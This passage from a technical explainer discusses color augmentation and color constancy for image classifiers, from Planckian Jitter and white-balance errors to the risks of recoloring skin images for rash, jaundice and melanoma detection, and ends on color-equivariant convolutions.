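Now replace the light E with another light E′ and divide the new pixel value by the old one. The reflectance and the sensitivity cancel out:

P′(c) / P(c) = E′(λc) / E(λc) = g(c)

The ratio g(c), called a gain, doesn't depend on the surface, so three gains, for red, green and blue, describe the change of light for every pixel. This is the von Kries model, which began as a description of how the eye's cone cells adapt to light. *Digital Color Imaging* notes that the model explains experiments on human vision only approximately.

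It is an approximation for cameras too. Varior, Wang and Lu (2014), in *Learning Invariant Color Features for Person Re-Identification*, point out that it is accurate for sensors that respond to a single wavelength, but that no real sensor does. Engineers use it anyway because it is simple and, according to *Deep Structured-Output Regression Learning for Computational Color Constancy* (2016), relatively stable in practice.

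Gains change colors but not the ratios between pixels. In neutral light, dividing the ripe tomato (200, 60, 40) by the gray plate (200, 200, 200) gives (1, 0.3, 0.2). Under the greenish lamp, the tomato is (80, 72, 32) and the plate is (80, 240, 160), which gives the same ratios. A 90° hue shift changes the ratios to (0.5, 1, 0.2). A classifier could therefore be invariant to every change of light and use these ratios to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

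### Lights from 3000 K to 15000 K

Planckian Jitter, the method of Zini and colleagues, takes its gains from the light of a black body, an idealized object that glows only because it is hot. Temperature, in kelvins (K), fixes the color of this light. At 3000 K, roughly the temperature of the filament in an old-fashioned bulb, it is orange, and at 15000 K it is bluish. Planck's law gives the power at each wavelength λ:

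power = 2πhc² / ( λ⁵ × (exp(hc / (kTλ)) − 1) )

Here T is the temperature, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant. By this formula, the power at 450 nanometers (blue) is about 0.24 times the power at 650 nanometers (red) when T is 3000 K, and about 2.9 times when T is 15000 K.

To recolor a training image, the program works through four steps:

1. Pick a temperature between 3000 K and 15000 K and compute the spectrum from 400 to 700 nanometers.
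2. Convert the spectrum to the color that a person with average eyesight would see, set its lightness to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and express the result as red, green and blue values.
3. Multiply the three channels of every pixel by these three values.
4. Adjust brightness and contrast.

The second step gives gains of about (1, 0.74, 0.42) for a warm light of 4000 K and about (0.53, 0.68, 1) for a cool light of 14000 K, with each set scaled so that its largest gain is 1. The table shows the results of applying both sets to the two tomatoes and the plate.

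| Pixel | Neutral light | Warm, 4000 K | Cool, 14000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato | 200, 60, 40 (hue 7.5°) | 200, 44, 17 (9°) | 106, 41, 40 (1°) |
| Unripe tomato | 100, 200, 40 (97.5°) | 100, 148, 17 (82°) | 53, 136, 40 (112°) |
| Gray plate | 200, 200, 200 (no hue) | 200, 148, 84 (33°) | 106, 136, 200 (221°) |

The gray plate turns orange in one light and blue in the other, but neither tomato's hue shifts by more than 16°, and their hues stay at least 73° apart. An unrestricted hue rotation instead leaves the plate gray and can turn the ripe tomato green. It can also reach every color on the wheel, while the black-body lights lie on a narrow curve from orange through white to blue.

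The method exaggerates the color of light at the warm end of this curve. Its second step reduces the light's lightness but keeps the other two color coordinates fixed, which makes the color more vivid. At 3000 K, the resulting blue gain is almost zero, far below what a real bulb of that temperature would produce.

### When two classes differ the way two lights do

A bound on lights can still make labels contradictory. Let a and b be the own colors of two classes, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gains of two permitted lights. Close crops of the two classes become identical, apart from brightness, when:

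a / b is proportional to g₂ / g₁, in all three channels

For the ripe and unripe tomatoes, a / b is (2, 0.3, 1) in red, green and blue. A change of light that made the unripe tomato look ripe would therefore have to weaken green strongly relative to both red and blue. Moving from the cool light to the warm one multiplies the channels by about (1.9, 1.1, 0.42), which raises red and lowers blue but leaves green in between. No change between two lights on the black-body curve can make one of these tomatoes look like the other, so training on such changes keeps the ripeness labels correct.

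White and pale orange petals, however, can look identical under different lighting. A white petal, (200, 200, 200), becomes (200, 148, 84) at 4000 K, and an orange petal gives the same pixel in neutral light if its own color is (200, 148, 84). If the two petals belong to different species, a close crop could show either, and training with fixed labels creates the same contradiction as hue shifts do for tomatoes.

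Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues observed in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020) that natural light varies most along the line from orange or yellow to blue. Classes that differ along this line are therefore the difficult ones. Limiting invariance to color changes that lighting could cause protects red-green differences much better than it protects the difference between a yellowish object and one lit by a warm lamp. Yellowed skin presents the same problem.

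### Testing the networks under other lights

Zini and colleagues tested whether networks trained with Planckian Jitter stay accurate when the lighting changes. They used the networks trained on ImageNet, with linear classifiers for birds and for vegetables and fruit, and treated all the photographs as if taken in white light. Then they recolored the test photographs to imitate lights of different color temperatures and measured accuracy again.

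Accuracy stayed stable from 4000 K to 14000 K with Planckian Jitter, but with default jitter it fell as the light moved away from white. Although default jitter includes much larger color changes, its hue shifts never tint a gray object, so it did not expose the network to the way walls, plates and gray feathers change under a warm or cool light. A classifier that used the features of both networks together was the most accurate under every light tested.

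Zini and colleagues generated the test lights with the same formula as the training lights, partly to confirm that the network had learned to ignore them. The result is little evidence of how the network would handle fluorescent tubes or colored lamps, and the test did not use photographs of real scenes taken under different lights. Stable accuracy also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On the original photographs, Planckian Jitter was slightly ahead on birds and slightly behind on vegetables and fruit.

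*What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) provides a more independent test by studying errors of white balance. In this step, a camera estimates the color of the light and multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate gains to cancel it. The camera then makes color changes that are not simple multiplications, such as raising the contrast or making some hues more vivid. Applying three gains to the finished photograph therefore can't accurately reproduce or undo a white-balance error.

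To imitate the errors more closely, Afifi and Brown started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten other versions of each, made with five color temperatures from 2850 K to 7500 K and two styles of processing. For each version, they fitted a formula that computes the new colors from the correct photograph's red, green and blue values, their squares and their products. To recolor a new picture, the program finds 25 photographs with a similar mix of colors and averages their formulas, giving more weight to the closest matches. When they recolored ImageNet's test images this way, six standard networks each lost between 10 and 11 points of accuracy.

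They then compared ways of training against such errors. For the fairest comparison, they collected 518 raw sensor files showing objects from the CIFAR-10 classes and used photo software to turn them into 15,098 test images. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy.

| Training images | Automatic white balance | Varied white balance |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| With hue, saturation and value jitter | 79.0% | 77.1% |
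| With random shifts of each channel | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| With imitated white-balance errors | 79.9% | 78.8% |

All three kinds of recoloring helped. The realistic kind did best, but it beat random channel shifts by only 0.9 points under varied white balance. On CIFAR-10 images that Afifi and Brown had recolored with their own method, the gap was 1.7 points, so tests that use the training method's own color changes can overstate its advantage. The classes were objects such as trucks and ships, whose identity rarely depends on color. Unrealistic jitter does little harm to accuracy on such classes, so the comparison can't show how much color signal each method preserves.

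### What a single patch can't reveal

A crop containing only an even patch of (200, 60, 40) could show a red object in white light or a pale gray object, (200, 200, 200), in a red light with gains (1, 0.3, 0.2). If the gains can take any value, some light will turn any given color into any other, as long as no channel is zero. All such evenly colored crops then belong to one recoloring set, and a classifier that is invariant to every possible light must give them all the same answer.

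Considering only likely lights rules out some of these explanations. No black-body light between 3000 K and 15000 K makes the gray plate as red as the tomato. But some of these lights can make it orange, so only the rest of the scene can show whether a patch of (200, 148, 84) is an orange object or a gray one under orange light.

Color constancy is the ability to recognize an object's own color under different lights. Most computer methods estimate the color of the light from the picture and divide every pixel by it. Since many combinations of light and surface could produce the same pixels, each method needs an assumption about the scene. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) describes the main methods. Gray world assumes that the colors in a scene average to gray in neutral light. White patch assumes that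 the brightest area is white. Gray edge assumes that the color differences across edges average to gray, which makes it less sensitive to large areas of one color.

These assumptions can destroy a color signal. A close crop of a ripe tomato averages (200, 60, 40), so gray world correction removes all the redness as if it came from the light, and the fruit turns gray. The same happens to an unripe tomato. Applying this correction before a ripeness classifier therefore removes the hue difference between ripe and unripe fruit in these crops. White patch may do better if the fruit is shiny, because a glint has the color of the lamp.

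*Adaptive Gray World-Based Color Normalization of Thin Blood Film Images* (2016) mentions that the expected average color can be taken from the same kind of scene under a known light instead of being assumed gray. On a packing line, it would be safer to compute the average from the conveyor belt than from the whole picture, because a crate of unripe fruit would lower the picture's red average and the correction would make the fruit look riper. Varior and colleagues observe that methods of this kind rest on different assumptions, so none of them works everywhere.

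### How much the surroundings help

Networks can learn color constancy without a fixed rule. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (2022), Flachot and colleagues used computer graphics to place objects of 2,115 shapes in a simple room with six colored patches on the back wall. They used 1,600 surface colors and 279 natural lights (236 spectra measured in forests and 43 standard daylight spectra). The network had to name the object's surface color, so color defined the class and changes in the light were only nuisance variation.

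The network identified the correct color out of 1,600 in 76% of images with new shapes and lights. A network trained and tested under only one kind of daylight reached 86%. Varying the light therefore made the task harder but left most of the color information usable. In another test with four new lights, median accuracy across colors was 80% for the network trained on many lights and 0% for the one trained on a single light.

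The network depended on the object's surroundings. When the researchers removed the six patches from the wall, its median accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. When they pasted the object into a room lit by a different light, the median was 0%. The room no longer showed the color of the lamp that had lit the object, so the network treated that color as part of the object's own.

The network also did better with familiar kinds of light. Flachot and colleagues used an index that equals 1 when a network fully discounts the light and about 0 when it doesn't discount it. In the 2020 version, the index averaged 0.96 under a yellow light, which is common in nature, and 0.82 under a red light that lay outside the range used in training.

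Even when the researchers divided each image by the true color of the light, as the von Kries model prescribes, the typical remaining color error was 2.9 units. People can just notice a difference of about 2.3. Gray world left an error of 4.6. Neighboring colors in the set were about 7.3 units apart, so the von Kries error alone would rarely turn one of these colors into another. That error arises partly because the walls reflect colored light onto the object. However, the study used matte objects in one artificial room, and photographs vary more.

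People depend on context as well. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared people in virtual reality with a network that predicts the surface color at each pixel. Both had to find a gray lizard among differently colored ones under neutral, red, green, blue or yellow light. A score of 100% means choosing the lizard whose surface is gray, and 0% means choosing the one that sends the same light to the eye as the gray lizard did under neutral light. The researchers then removed one clue to the lighting at a time. The table shows the average change in score indoors, in percentage points.

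| Change to the scene | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Recolor the objects to cancel the light's effect on the average color | −74.5 | −87.1 |
| Keep the surface under the lizard the same color in every light | −23.8 | −17.0 |
| Add a bright object that stays neutral in every light | −8.0 | −0.1 |

The human labels used to check a color bound depend on how much of the scene people see. If people see only a tight crop, they lack the clues they need to account for the lighting, and they may call a ripe tomato unripe because the light was green. If they see the whole scene, they can judge the fruit itself. The labelers should therefore see the same amount of the scene as the classifier.

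### Where three gains are not enough

The von Kries model fails in several common situations, and some of them destroy information that no correction can restore.

A pure red LED has gains of about (1, 0, 0). The ripe tomato and the gray plate both become (200, 0, 0), so even their ratio no longer distinguishes them. A white-looking lamp made from a few narrow LED peaks can shift the colors of two surfaces by different amounts even if they look alike in daylight, so no single set of three gains fits the whole picture.

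A tomato between a window and a lamp can be bluish on one side and orange on the other, so each part of the picture needs its own color-channel gains. *Artificial Color Constancy via GoogLeNet with Angular Loss Function* (2018) acknowledges that scenes can have several lights but, like much work in the field, estimates only one light color for the whole image.

Outdoors, a shaded area gets light from the blue sky but no direct sun, so a shadow changes color as well as brightness, and only in part of the picture. Zini and colleagues list shadows, secondary lights and light reflected between objects as effects that a better augmentation should include.

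A camera clips values above its maximum, which is 255 on the usual scale. If a warm light multiplies red by 1.35, red values of 190 and 220 are both recorded as 255. Dividing by 1.35 afterwards gives 189 for both, so the correction can't recover the difference between the two surfaces.

The pixel formula multiplies the light by a reflectance, but a traffic lamp emits its own light. At sunset, the road and the lamp's housing turn orange while the lit lens hardly changes. An augmentation that multiplies the whole picture by warm gains also changes the lens. At 4000 K, it shifts a yellow lamp from (255, 200, 0) to (255, 148, 0), which lowers its hue from 47° to 35°. The AnchorReasoning color rule accepts yellow only from 40° upward, so it would classify the lamp as red.

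Unlike a change in the weather, the camera's white balance multiplies the lamp's color values by the same gains as the rest of the image. For traffic lights, an engineer should therefore choose gains that imitate camera errors rather than changes in the weather, and check that they don't turn yellow into red.

### More realistic lights

*Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) goes beyond the black-body curve. It randomly recolors each training image with one of eleven standard lights or leaves it unchanged. The lights include a tungsten bulb, four kinds of daylight and three fluorescent lamps. The paper trains networks to estimate a scene's lighting and doesn't measure the effect on classifiers, but the same lights would suit a classifier for indoor photographs.

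*Dior* (2026) deals with mixed light for a model that changes the lighting of images. It relies on the fact that light adds up. If a computer renders a scene once for each lamp, the picture with all the lamps on is the sum of the separate pictures, as long as the pixel values are proportional to the amount of light:

combined picture = sum over lamps of [ weight × picture lit by that lamp ] + picture lit by the surroundings

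Giving each lamp its own color and intensity produces tinted shadows and objects with a different color on each side, which scaling the three color channels across the whole image can't do. But the method needs a separate picture for every lamp, which ordinary photo collections don't have.

Another option is to train the network to keep information about the lighting instead of ignoring it. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) criticizes the usual brightness and hue augmentation for encouraging invariance to lighting without making the features encode the lighting. A network that encodes the lighting could, in principle, use that information to interpret the object's color.

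For a fixed site, measuring the lights may be simpler than any of these methods. An engineer can photograph a gray card under each lamp and at different times of day. If the card's RGB values are (200, 200, 200) in neutral light and (160, 200, 180) under a particular lamp, the gains are (0.8, 1, 0.9). The engineer can then train the model with the measured gains and small variations around them. This color bound includes the greenish lamp only if the site has one.

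### Is it enough to leave hue unaltered?

A simpler rule is to vary saturation, brightness and contrast but never hue. Watanabe and colleagues followed this rule in the robot study, and the robot could still choose between a red ball and a blue one. The rule preserves the color information whenever hue separates the classes, because it leaves the hue of every training image unchanged.

The rule does not cover the whole effect of colored light. Training with unaltered hue includes no examples resembling the greenish lamp's effect on the tomato or the plate. The robot was still robust to colored spotlights, perhaps because its cameras adjust white balance automatically. But the researchers used only red, green and blue for the real spotlights, kept each one constant during a trial, and did not examine shadows or reflections separately.

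Leaving hue unaltered misses more of the effect of lighting when colors are pale than when they are vivid. The ripe tomato's hue stayed between 1° and 9° from 4000 K to 14000 K, so the rule misses little for a vivid red under ordinary light. A pale pink of (220, 190, 190) has a hue of 0°, but the warm light turns it into (220, 141, 80), an orange with a hue of 26°, and the cool light turns it into (117, 129, 190), a blue with a hue of 230°. The hue of a pale color depends more on the lamp than on the object, so a network trained with hue unaltered may rely on it too much.

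## Why are skin images a hard case?

Skin images are a hard case because illness, skin tone, lighting and the camera all change the same three color channels, and illness often changes them least. Redness can signal inflammation, yellowing can signal jaundice, and pallor can signal anemia or poor blood flow. The colors inside a mole help doctors recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A classifier may mistake yellow lamplight on the skin for jaundice unless it is trained to ignore some color variation, but if it ignores too much, it loses the signs of illness as well.

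### What each sign does to the recorded color

Two pigments give skin most of its color: brown melanin and hemoglobin, the red pigment of blood. *Generation of skin tone and pigmented region‐modified images* describes simple ways to estimate both from a photograph. They start from optical density, OD = −log(I / I₀), where I is the light that the skin returns and I₀ the light that fell on it:

- melanin index = OD in the red channel
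- erythema index = OD in the green channel − OD in the red channel

Erythema is redness of the skin. Hemoglobin absorbs much more green light than red, so inflamed skin, which holds more blood, has a higher erythema index. Skin with pallor has less blood near the surface, so it reflects more green light. In jaundice, the yellow substance bilirubin builds up in the body and absorbs blue light.

Researchers often report skin color in CIELAB, a color space with three coordinates. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow (*Reflectance spectroscopy*). In *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*, Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a handheld meter to compare the reddest part of a rash with unaffected skin on the inner arm in 44 patients.

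| Site | L* | a* | b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected skin | 60.6 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Rash | 52.1 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

On an ordinary screen, these averages correspond to pixel values of about (169, 141, 119) and (155, 116, 99). The rash was redder and darker but no yellower. The change in a* varied widely among patients, with a standard deviation of 6.5, larger than the average change of 5.6.

Changing the camera can have a larger effect than that. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025) compared facial photographs of 965 Korean subjects. The average a* was 17.9 with a professional-style camera but 10.1 to 10.5 with a phone and a tablet, and the average b* fell from 29.1 to about 15. Without correction, switching from the camera to the phone could hide a typical rash.

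### Redness on darker skin

On darker skin, redness may look violet, gray or brown, according to Aoki and colleagues, and doctors can miss it or underestimate its severity. Melanin absorbs light across the visible spectrum and weakens the signal from blood.

The same amount of inflammation also changes a dark pixel by fewer levels than a light one. In the averages above, the rash reflected about 35% less green light than unaffected skin. If a hypothetical darker skin pixel of (90, 62, 48) loses the same shares of red, green and blue light, it becomes (82, 50, 39). Its green value drops by 12 levels, compared with 25 on the lighter skin. Melanin also masks the blood signal, which would shrink the change further.

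A meter doesn't fully solve the problem. Aoki and colleagues found higher erythema (redness) readings in patients with darker skin, and suggest the meter may detect inflammation that the eye misses. But the readings also rose with melanin on unaffected skin, with a correlation of 0.52, so the meter may have counted some melanin as redness. Only one patient had the darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which classify skin by its reaction to the sun.

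### Would a bound on lighting hide these signs?

Limiting color changes to those of black-body light, as Planckian Jitter does, still allows shifts between orange and blue. Whether these shifts obscure a clinical sign depends on how closely the sign resembles a change of lamp. We can compare three changes to the average unaffected skin in the rash study: the measured rash, a change of lamp from 6500 K to a warmer 4700 K, and the loss of a third of the blue light, as a simple stand-in for jaundice. The first two columns give the remaining green and blue light, relative to red.

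| Change | Green / red | Blue / red | Change in a* | Change in b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 0.80 | 0.83 | +5.6 | −0.5 |
| Warmer lamp | 0.80 | 0.56 | +5.0 | +12.4 |
| A third less blue | 1.00 | 0.67 | −2.6 | +10.9 |

The warmer lamp shifts a* much as a rash does and b* much as jaundice does. Using both coordinates separates the three changes, but on a plot of a* against b*, the lamp's direction lies about 73° from that of the rash and only 35° from that of yellowing. Training a classifier to ignore black-body lighting therefore puts its ability to detect yellowing at greater risk than its ability to detect redness, though it needn't lose either completely.

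Redness and yellowing are harder to protect when they occur together. Multiplying the ratios for the rash by those for the blue loss gives 0.80 for green and 0.56 for blue, the same ratios as for the warmer lamp. A close crop of skin that is both redder and yellower can therefore match healthy skin under that lamp, apart from brightness, and a fully invariant classifier can't distinguish them.

This calculation assumes that bilirubin removes only blue light. If it also removed some green, yellowing would resemble a change of lamp even more closely. Real lamps can also vary in color from green to pink, which would make redness harder to distinguish from a change of lamp.

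### Measuring jaundice with a reference color

Newborns often have jaundice, and severe cases can damage the brain. A blood test measures bilirubin reliably, so researchers can compare a color measurement with the true severity instead of with a person's visual judgment.

One way to separate yellowing from lighting is to put a card of known colors in every picture. Software can use a gray patch to measure how much the lamp and camera scale each color channel, then undo that scaling in the skin pixels. With more patches, it can also correct mixing between channels. *Color correction of uncalibrated images for the classification of human skin color* found that skin-colored patches worked best for measuring skin tone.

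*Iterative Development, Validation, and Certification of a Smartphone System* reports that, under varying light, only a card gave the accuracy its developers needed, and they abandoned the alternatives. Even so, estimates from their first pilot had almost no correlation with blood bilirubin (0.04). They concluded that the most important improvement would be in how people took the pictures.

Later results with other apps were much better. *Innovative approaches to neonatal jaundice diagnosis and management in low-resourced settings* reviews several of them. BiliCam, which photographs the skin over the breastbone alongside a card, detected every baby with at least 291 micromoles of bilirubin per liter of blood and correctly cleared 76% of the others. Biliscan, tested in Singapore, detected 77% of the babies who needed light treatment and cleared 71% of the rest. The two results aren't directly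 comparable because the studies used different babies and different definitions of severe jaundice.

A third app, Picterus, also includes a color calibration step. In a study of 302 newborns described in *Demystifying non-invasive approaches for screening jaundice in low resource settings*, it detected all the severe cases and ruled out severe jaundice in 69% of the other babies. The review calls these results promising for Caucasian newborns, so they give little evidence about babies with darker skin.

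Removing the lamp's color doesn't remove the effect of melanin. *Skin color influences transcutaneous bilirubin measurements* reports laboratory tests of devices that estimate bilirubin by shining light into the skin. The devices underestimated bilirubin more as the skin color grew darker and bilirubin rose. Earlier studies of babies had disagreed, and some found overestimates on darker skin.

The white of the eye, or sclera, avoids this difficulty because it contains no melanin. In 87 newborns, *Jaundice Eye Color Index (JECI)* found a correlation of −0.73 between bilirubin and the blue share of the sclera's color. The raw blue value, which also depends on brightness, had a correlation of only −0.47. The index itself uses X, Y and Z, three standard values that describe a color as an average human eye responds to it:

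JECI = 0.358 − Z / (X + Y + Z)

The constant is the value for white in standard daylight, so white has an index of 0 and yellow has a positive index. A warm lamp can raise the index by more than the differences being measured. *Smartphone screening for neonatal jaundice via ambient-subtracted sclera chromaticity* (Outlaw, Nixon and colleagues, 2020) tested its method on printed patches with indices from 0 to 0.1. Without correction, a white patch under black-body light at 4200 K has an index of about 0.1, the same as the yellowest patch in that test. At 2700 K, the index is about 0.23.

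Their phone app removes the room light without a card. It takes one photograph while the phone's white screen lights the baby's face and another with the screen off, then subtracts the second from the first. This leaves the light from the screen, whose color the researchers know. They compared estimates for 37 babies with blood tests. The table gives the correlations for JECI and for a model that uses two color coordinates instead of one.

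| Color measure | Room light included | Room light removed |
|---|---|---|
| JECI | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Two coordinates | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Removing the room light improved both models. The second coordinate helped more while the room light was still present, as one would expect if yellowing and warm light differ partly in green. With only 37 babies, this pattern could also be due to chance.

The better model caught all nine babies with bilirubin above 250 micromoles per liter and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 28. Outlaw and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same babies, so these figures are probably optimistic. They also photographed 47 of the original 51 babies in one room with fluorescent lights, and they could not get a usable pair of pictures for 12 babies. The method needs a still eye, unchanged room light and access to the camera's raw values. A healthy sclera also isn't always white,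 and a newborn's can look bluish because it is thin.

### Color correction for melanoma

The color correction that helps with moles could remove the color of jaundice from an image altogether. A mole leaves healthy skin in the picture for comparison, but jaundice can color all the visible skin.

Barata, Celebi and Marques (2014), in *Improving Dermoscopy Image Classification Using Color Constancy*, studied magnified photographs of moles and melanomas. Their main method, Shades of Gray, estimates the light in each channel from all its pixel values I:

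estimated light = (average of Iᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the gray world method. As p grows, bright pixels count for more, and the method approaches white patch. The researchers used p = 6 and trained simple classifiers on either color or texture. In the table, accuracy is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles that the classifier recognized.

| Images and features | No correction | Shades of Gray |
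|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals, color | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| Three hospitals, texture | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| One source, color | 84.1% | 84.3% |

Color correction helped greatly when cameras and lamps differed between hospitals and a classifier relied on color. It made almost no difference when all the images came from one source, so most of the gain probably came from removing differences between hospitals.

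Gray world performed nearly as well, at 77.0%, even though it attributed much of the skin's own color to the light. Its average estimate of the light was (0.70, 0.54, 0.45), whereas white light would be (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Dividing the whole picture by a reddish estimate keeps the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, but it would turn a close-up of jaundiced skin gray, just as it turned the close crop of tomato gray.

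To augment their training data, Galdran, Alvarez-Gila and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis*, estimated the light in 2,000 images, removed it, and gave each image the estimated light of another image chosen at random. On 150 validation images, their network ranked a melanoma above another lesion 79.1% of the time. They did not report results for the same network without the augmentation, so this doesn't show whether the recoloring helped.

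The estimated lights were mostly reddish and yellowish, and Galdran and colleagues suspected that their method had sometimes mistaken skin color for the color of the light. If so, it also exchanged skin tones between patients. This could help a melanoma classifier work across skin tones, but for a classifier of rashes or jaundice, it could put one patient's redness or yellowing on another's image without changing the label.

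A recolored image can look realistic and still have the wrong label. *Convolutional Neural Network Committees for Melanoma Classification* (2017) limited its color changes based on a specialist's judgment of how natural the altered images looked. Such a check rules out green skin, but a photo of a healthy baby recolored to look jaundiced could pass and still be labeled healthy unless clinicians relabeled it.

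### Newer ways to recolor skin

In *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*, Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a photograph's overall skin color into a list of numbers. A second network uses the list to recolor a colorless copy of the picture, so changing the numbers changes the skin color. They also photographed skin with different amounts of blood flow, under different lamps and with different white-balance settings, and found that each factor changed the numbers in a different way.

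The list therefore contains a clinical sign as well as nuisance variation. One of their methods replaces every image's list with the average, which could remove widespread redness or pallor along with the lamp's tint. To protect scars and ink marks, the program keeps the original colors wherever the network reproduces the unaltered picture poorly, but this wouldn't protect widespread yellowing if the network reproduced it well.

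Yang and colleagues tested only whether a classifier could distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. Accuracy averaged 77.2% when they recolored training images to match the skin colors of the test set, and 76.4% when they gave all images the average color. An earlier recoloring method scored 76.1%. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, and the test doesn't measure accuracy on diseases that change the color of the whole skin.

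Another approach recolors only the skin around a lesion. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) located each lesion using maps of the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. They kept the lesion's pixels and replaced the rest with artificial skin in tones from very light to very dark. The task was to distinguish melanomas from other lesions, and the main test set contained 342 images. The table also shows accuracy on 100 real photographs of dark skin and how often the answer changed when they replaced the skin around a test lesion.

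| Training images | Main test | Changed answers | Real dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of both classes | 84.8% | 19.8% | 64.0% |
| Equal numbers, skin replaced | 83.6% | 5.4% | 66.0% |
| All images, unaltered | 74.3% | not reported | 82.0% |

Replacing the skin made the answers much more stable without a significant loss of clean accuracy. But accuracy on real dark skin rose by only 2 points, and a network trained on all the unaltered images did far better on dark skin. Attia and Mukherjee attribute this to its larger and more varied training set. When they tested on replaced skin, artificial skin with random colors worked as well as realistic tones, so the benefit seems to come from varying the surroundings rather than from imitating darker skin.

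An earlier version of the method also altered the lesion's own color and brightness. A network trained with this jitter alone scored 79.8% on the main test, compared with 82.7% for one trained with replaced skin. The lower score could mean that the network had lost useful color information, but a network trained with both changes also scored 82.7%, so the comparison is weak evidence that jitter removed a clinical sign.

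Attia and Mukherjee expect the method to transfer to conditions that cause redness, because it leaves the lesion untouched. But if the program surrounds the average rash pixel, (155, 116, 99), with the darker skin, (90, 62, 48), the rash is much lighter than the skin around it, whereas rashes in the 2026 measurements were usually darker than the patient's own skin. A network trained on such pictures could learn the wrong appearance of redness on dark skin. In jaundice, there may be no unaffected skin to replace.

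### Does color augmentation reduce unequal accuracy?

The case for color augmentation is strongest when skin tone is only nuisance variation. *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation* (2022), for example, trains networks to find the pixels that show human skin, where the correct label is "skin" whatever the tone. It argues that heavy reliance on color has caused bias between skin tones, and uses recolored images to make the network rely more on texture and context. When the task is to detect redness or jaundice, recoloring can make an image look like it shows a different patient, but it can also change how healthy the patient looks.

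A smaller accuracy gap between skin tones doesn't by itself show that augmentation helped. Suppose a jaundice classifier detects 90% of cases on light skin and 70% on dark skin. The table gives two hypothetical results of training with color augmentation, assuming the same false alarm rate throughout.

| Result | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Augmentation helps | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
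| Augmentation hides the sign | 72% | 70% | 2 points |

The last row has the smallest gap only because the classifier now misses more cases on light skin. Researchers therefore need to report the detection rate for each skin tone, as well as the gap.

Grouping patients by skin tone is difficult because the usual measure overlaps the clinical signs. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) gives the formula for the individual typology angle, in which a higher angle means lighter skin:

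ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

In Aoki and colleagues' patients, this angle averaged 34.4° on unaffected skin and 5.7° on the rash. By their categories, the unaffected skin was "intermediate" and the rash was "brown". Yellowing has a similar effect. If the average unaffected skin reflected a third less blue light, its angle would fall from 34° to about 21°, which is in the "tan" category. A warmer lamp can cause the same fall, and *TrustSkin* (2025) lists sensitivity to lighting among the measure's limitations.

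Attia and Mukherjee tried to group their test images by this angle but gave up when they found that many "dark" images contained shadows, hair or dark lesions. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) found that measures of fairness changed with how they divided skin colors into categories. Measuring skin tone on unaffected skin with a calibrated device would make the comparison sounder. Jaundice may leave no unaffected skin, so the tone would have to come from an earlier picture or a measurement less sensitive to yellow.

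None of these studies trained a jaundice or rash classifier with and without color jitter and compared the results by skin tone. To do so for jaundice, researchers could photograph each baby under several lamps, with a color card in view, and take a blood test at the same time. Estimates for the same baby should vary less between lamps whether the jitter helps or hides the color sign of jaundice. If it helps, the estimates should still rise with blood bilirubin in every skin-tone group, but if it hides the sign, they should differ less between babies with low and high bilirubin. Researchers could also use the card to measure how much color variation remains after correction, and limit any further jitter to that amount.

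## Can a classifier use color and still withstand color changes?

A classifier can use color and still withstand color changes if the changes are too small to turn one class into another. For example, a tomato classifier with its boundary at 50° can use hue and still withstand hue shifts of up to 40°. Several network designs keep color information in the features to make such classifiers easier to train. This often raises accuracy, but it doesn't make the predictions robust. The designs that withstand large hue shifts do so mainly by discarding most of the color information before classification.

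### Copying a filter around the color wheel

The color-equivariant convolution of Lengyel and colleagues reuses each filter at several hues:

1. Take a filter from the first layer. At each position it has three weights, one each for red, green and blue.
2. Rotate the hue of these weights by a fixed angle to make each copy. Three copies are 120° apart.
3. Apply every copy to the image and store the responses side by side, in one slot per copy.
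4. Give the filters in later layers weights for every slot, and make their copies by moving these weights around the slots in a circle.
5. Before the final decision, either pass on all the slots or keep only the largest response across them, which is called pooling.

The rotation in the second step treats a color as a point in space, with red, green and blue as the three axes. Grays lie on the diagonal from black to white. Turning the space around this diagonal changes the hue of every color and leaves the grays in place. For an angle θ, the matrix is:

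H(θ) = [ p q r ; r p q ; q r p ]

- p = cos θ + (1 − cos θ)/3
- q = (1 − cos θ)/3 − (sin θ)/√3
- r = (1 − cos θ)/3 + (sin θ)/√3

Semicolons separate the rows, so the new red value is p × red + q × green + r × blue. At 120°, p and q are 0 and r is 1, so the matrix only swaps channels.

Suppose a single-pixel filter has the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), so it responds to red. Its copies have the weights (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1). The table shows their responses.

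| Pixel | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato (200, 60, 40) | 150 | −60 | −90 | 150 |
| Ripe tomato shifted by 120° (40, 200, 60) | −90 | 150 | −60 | 150 |
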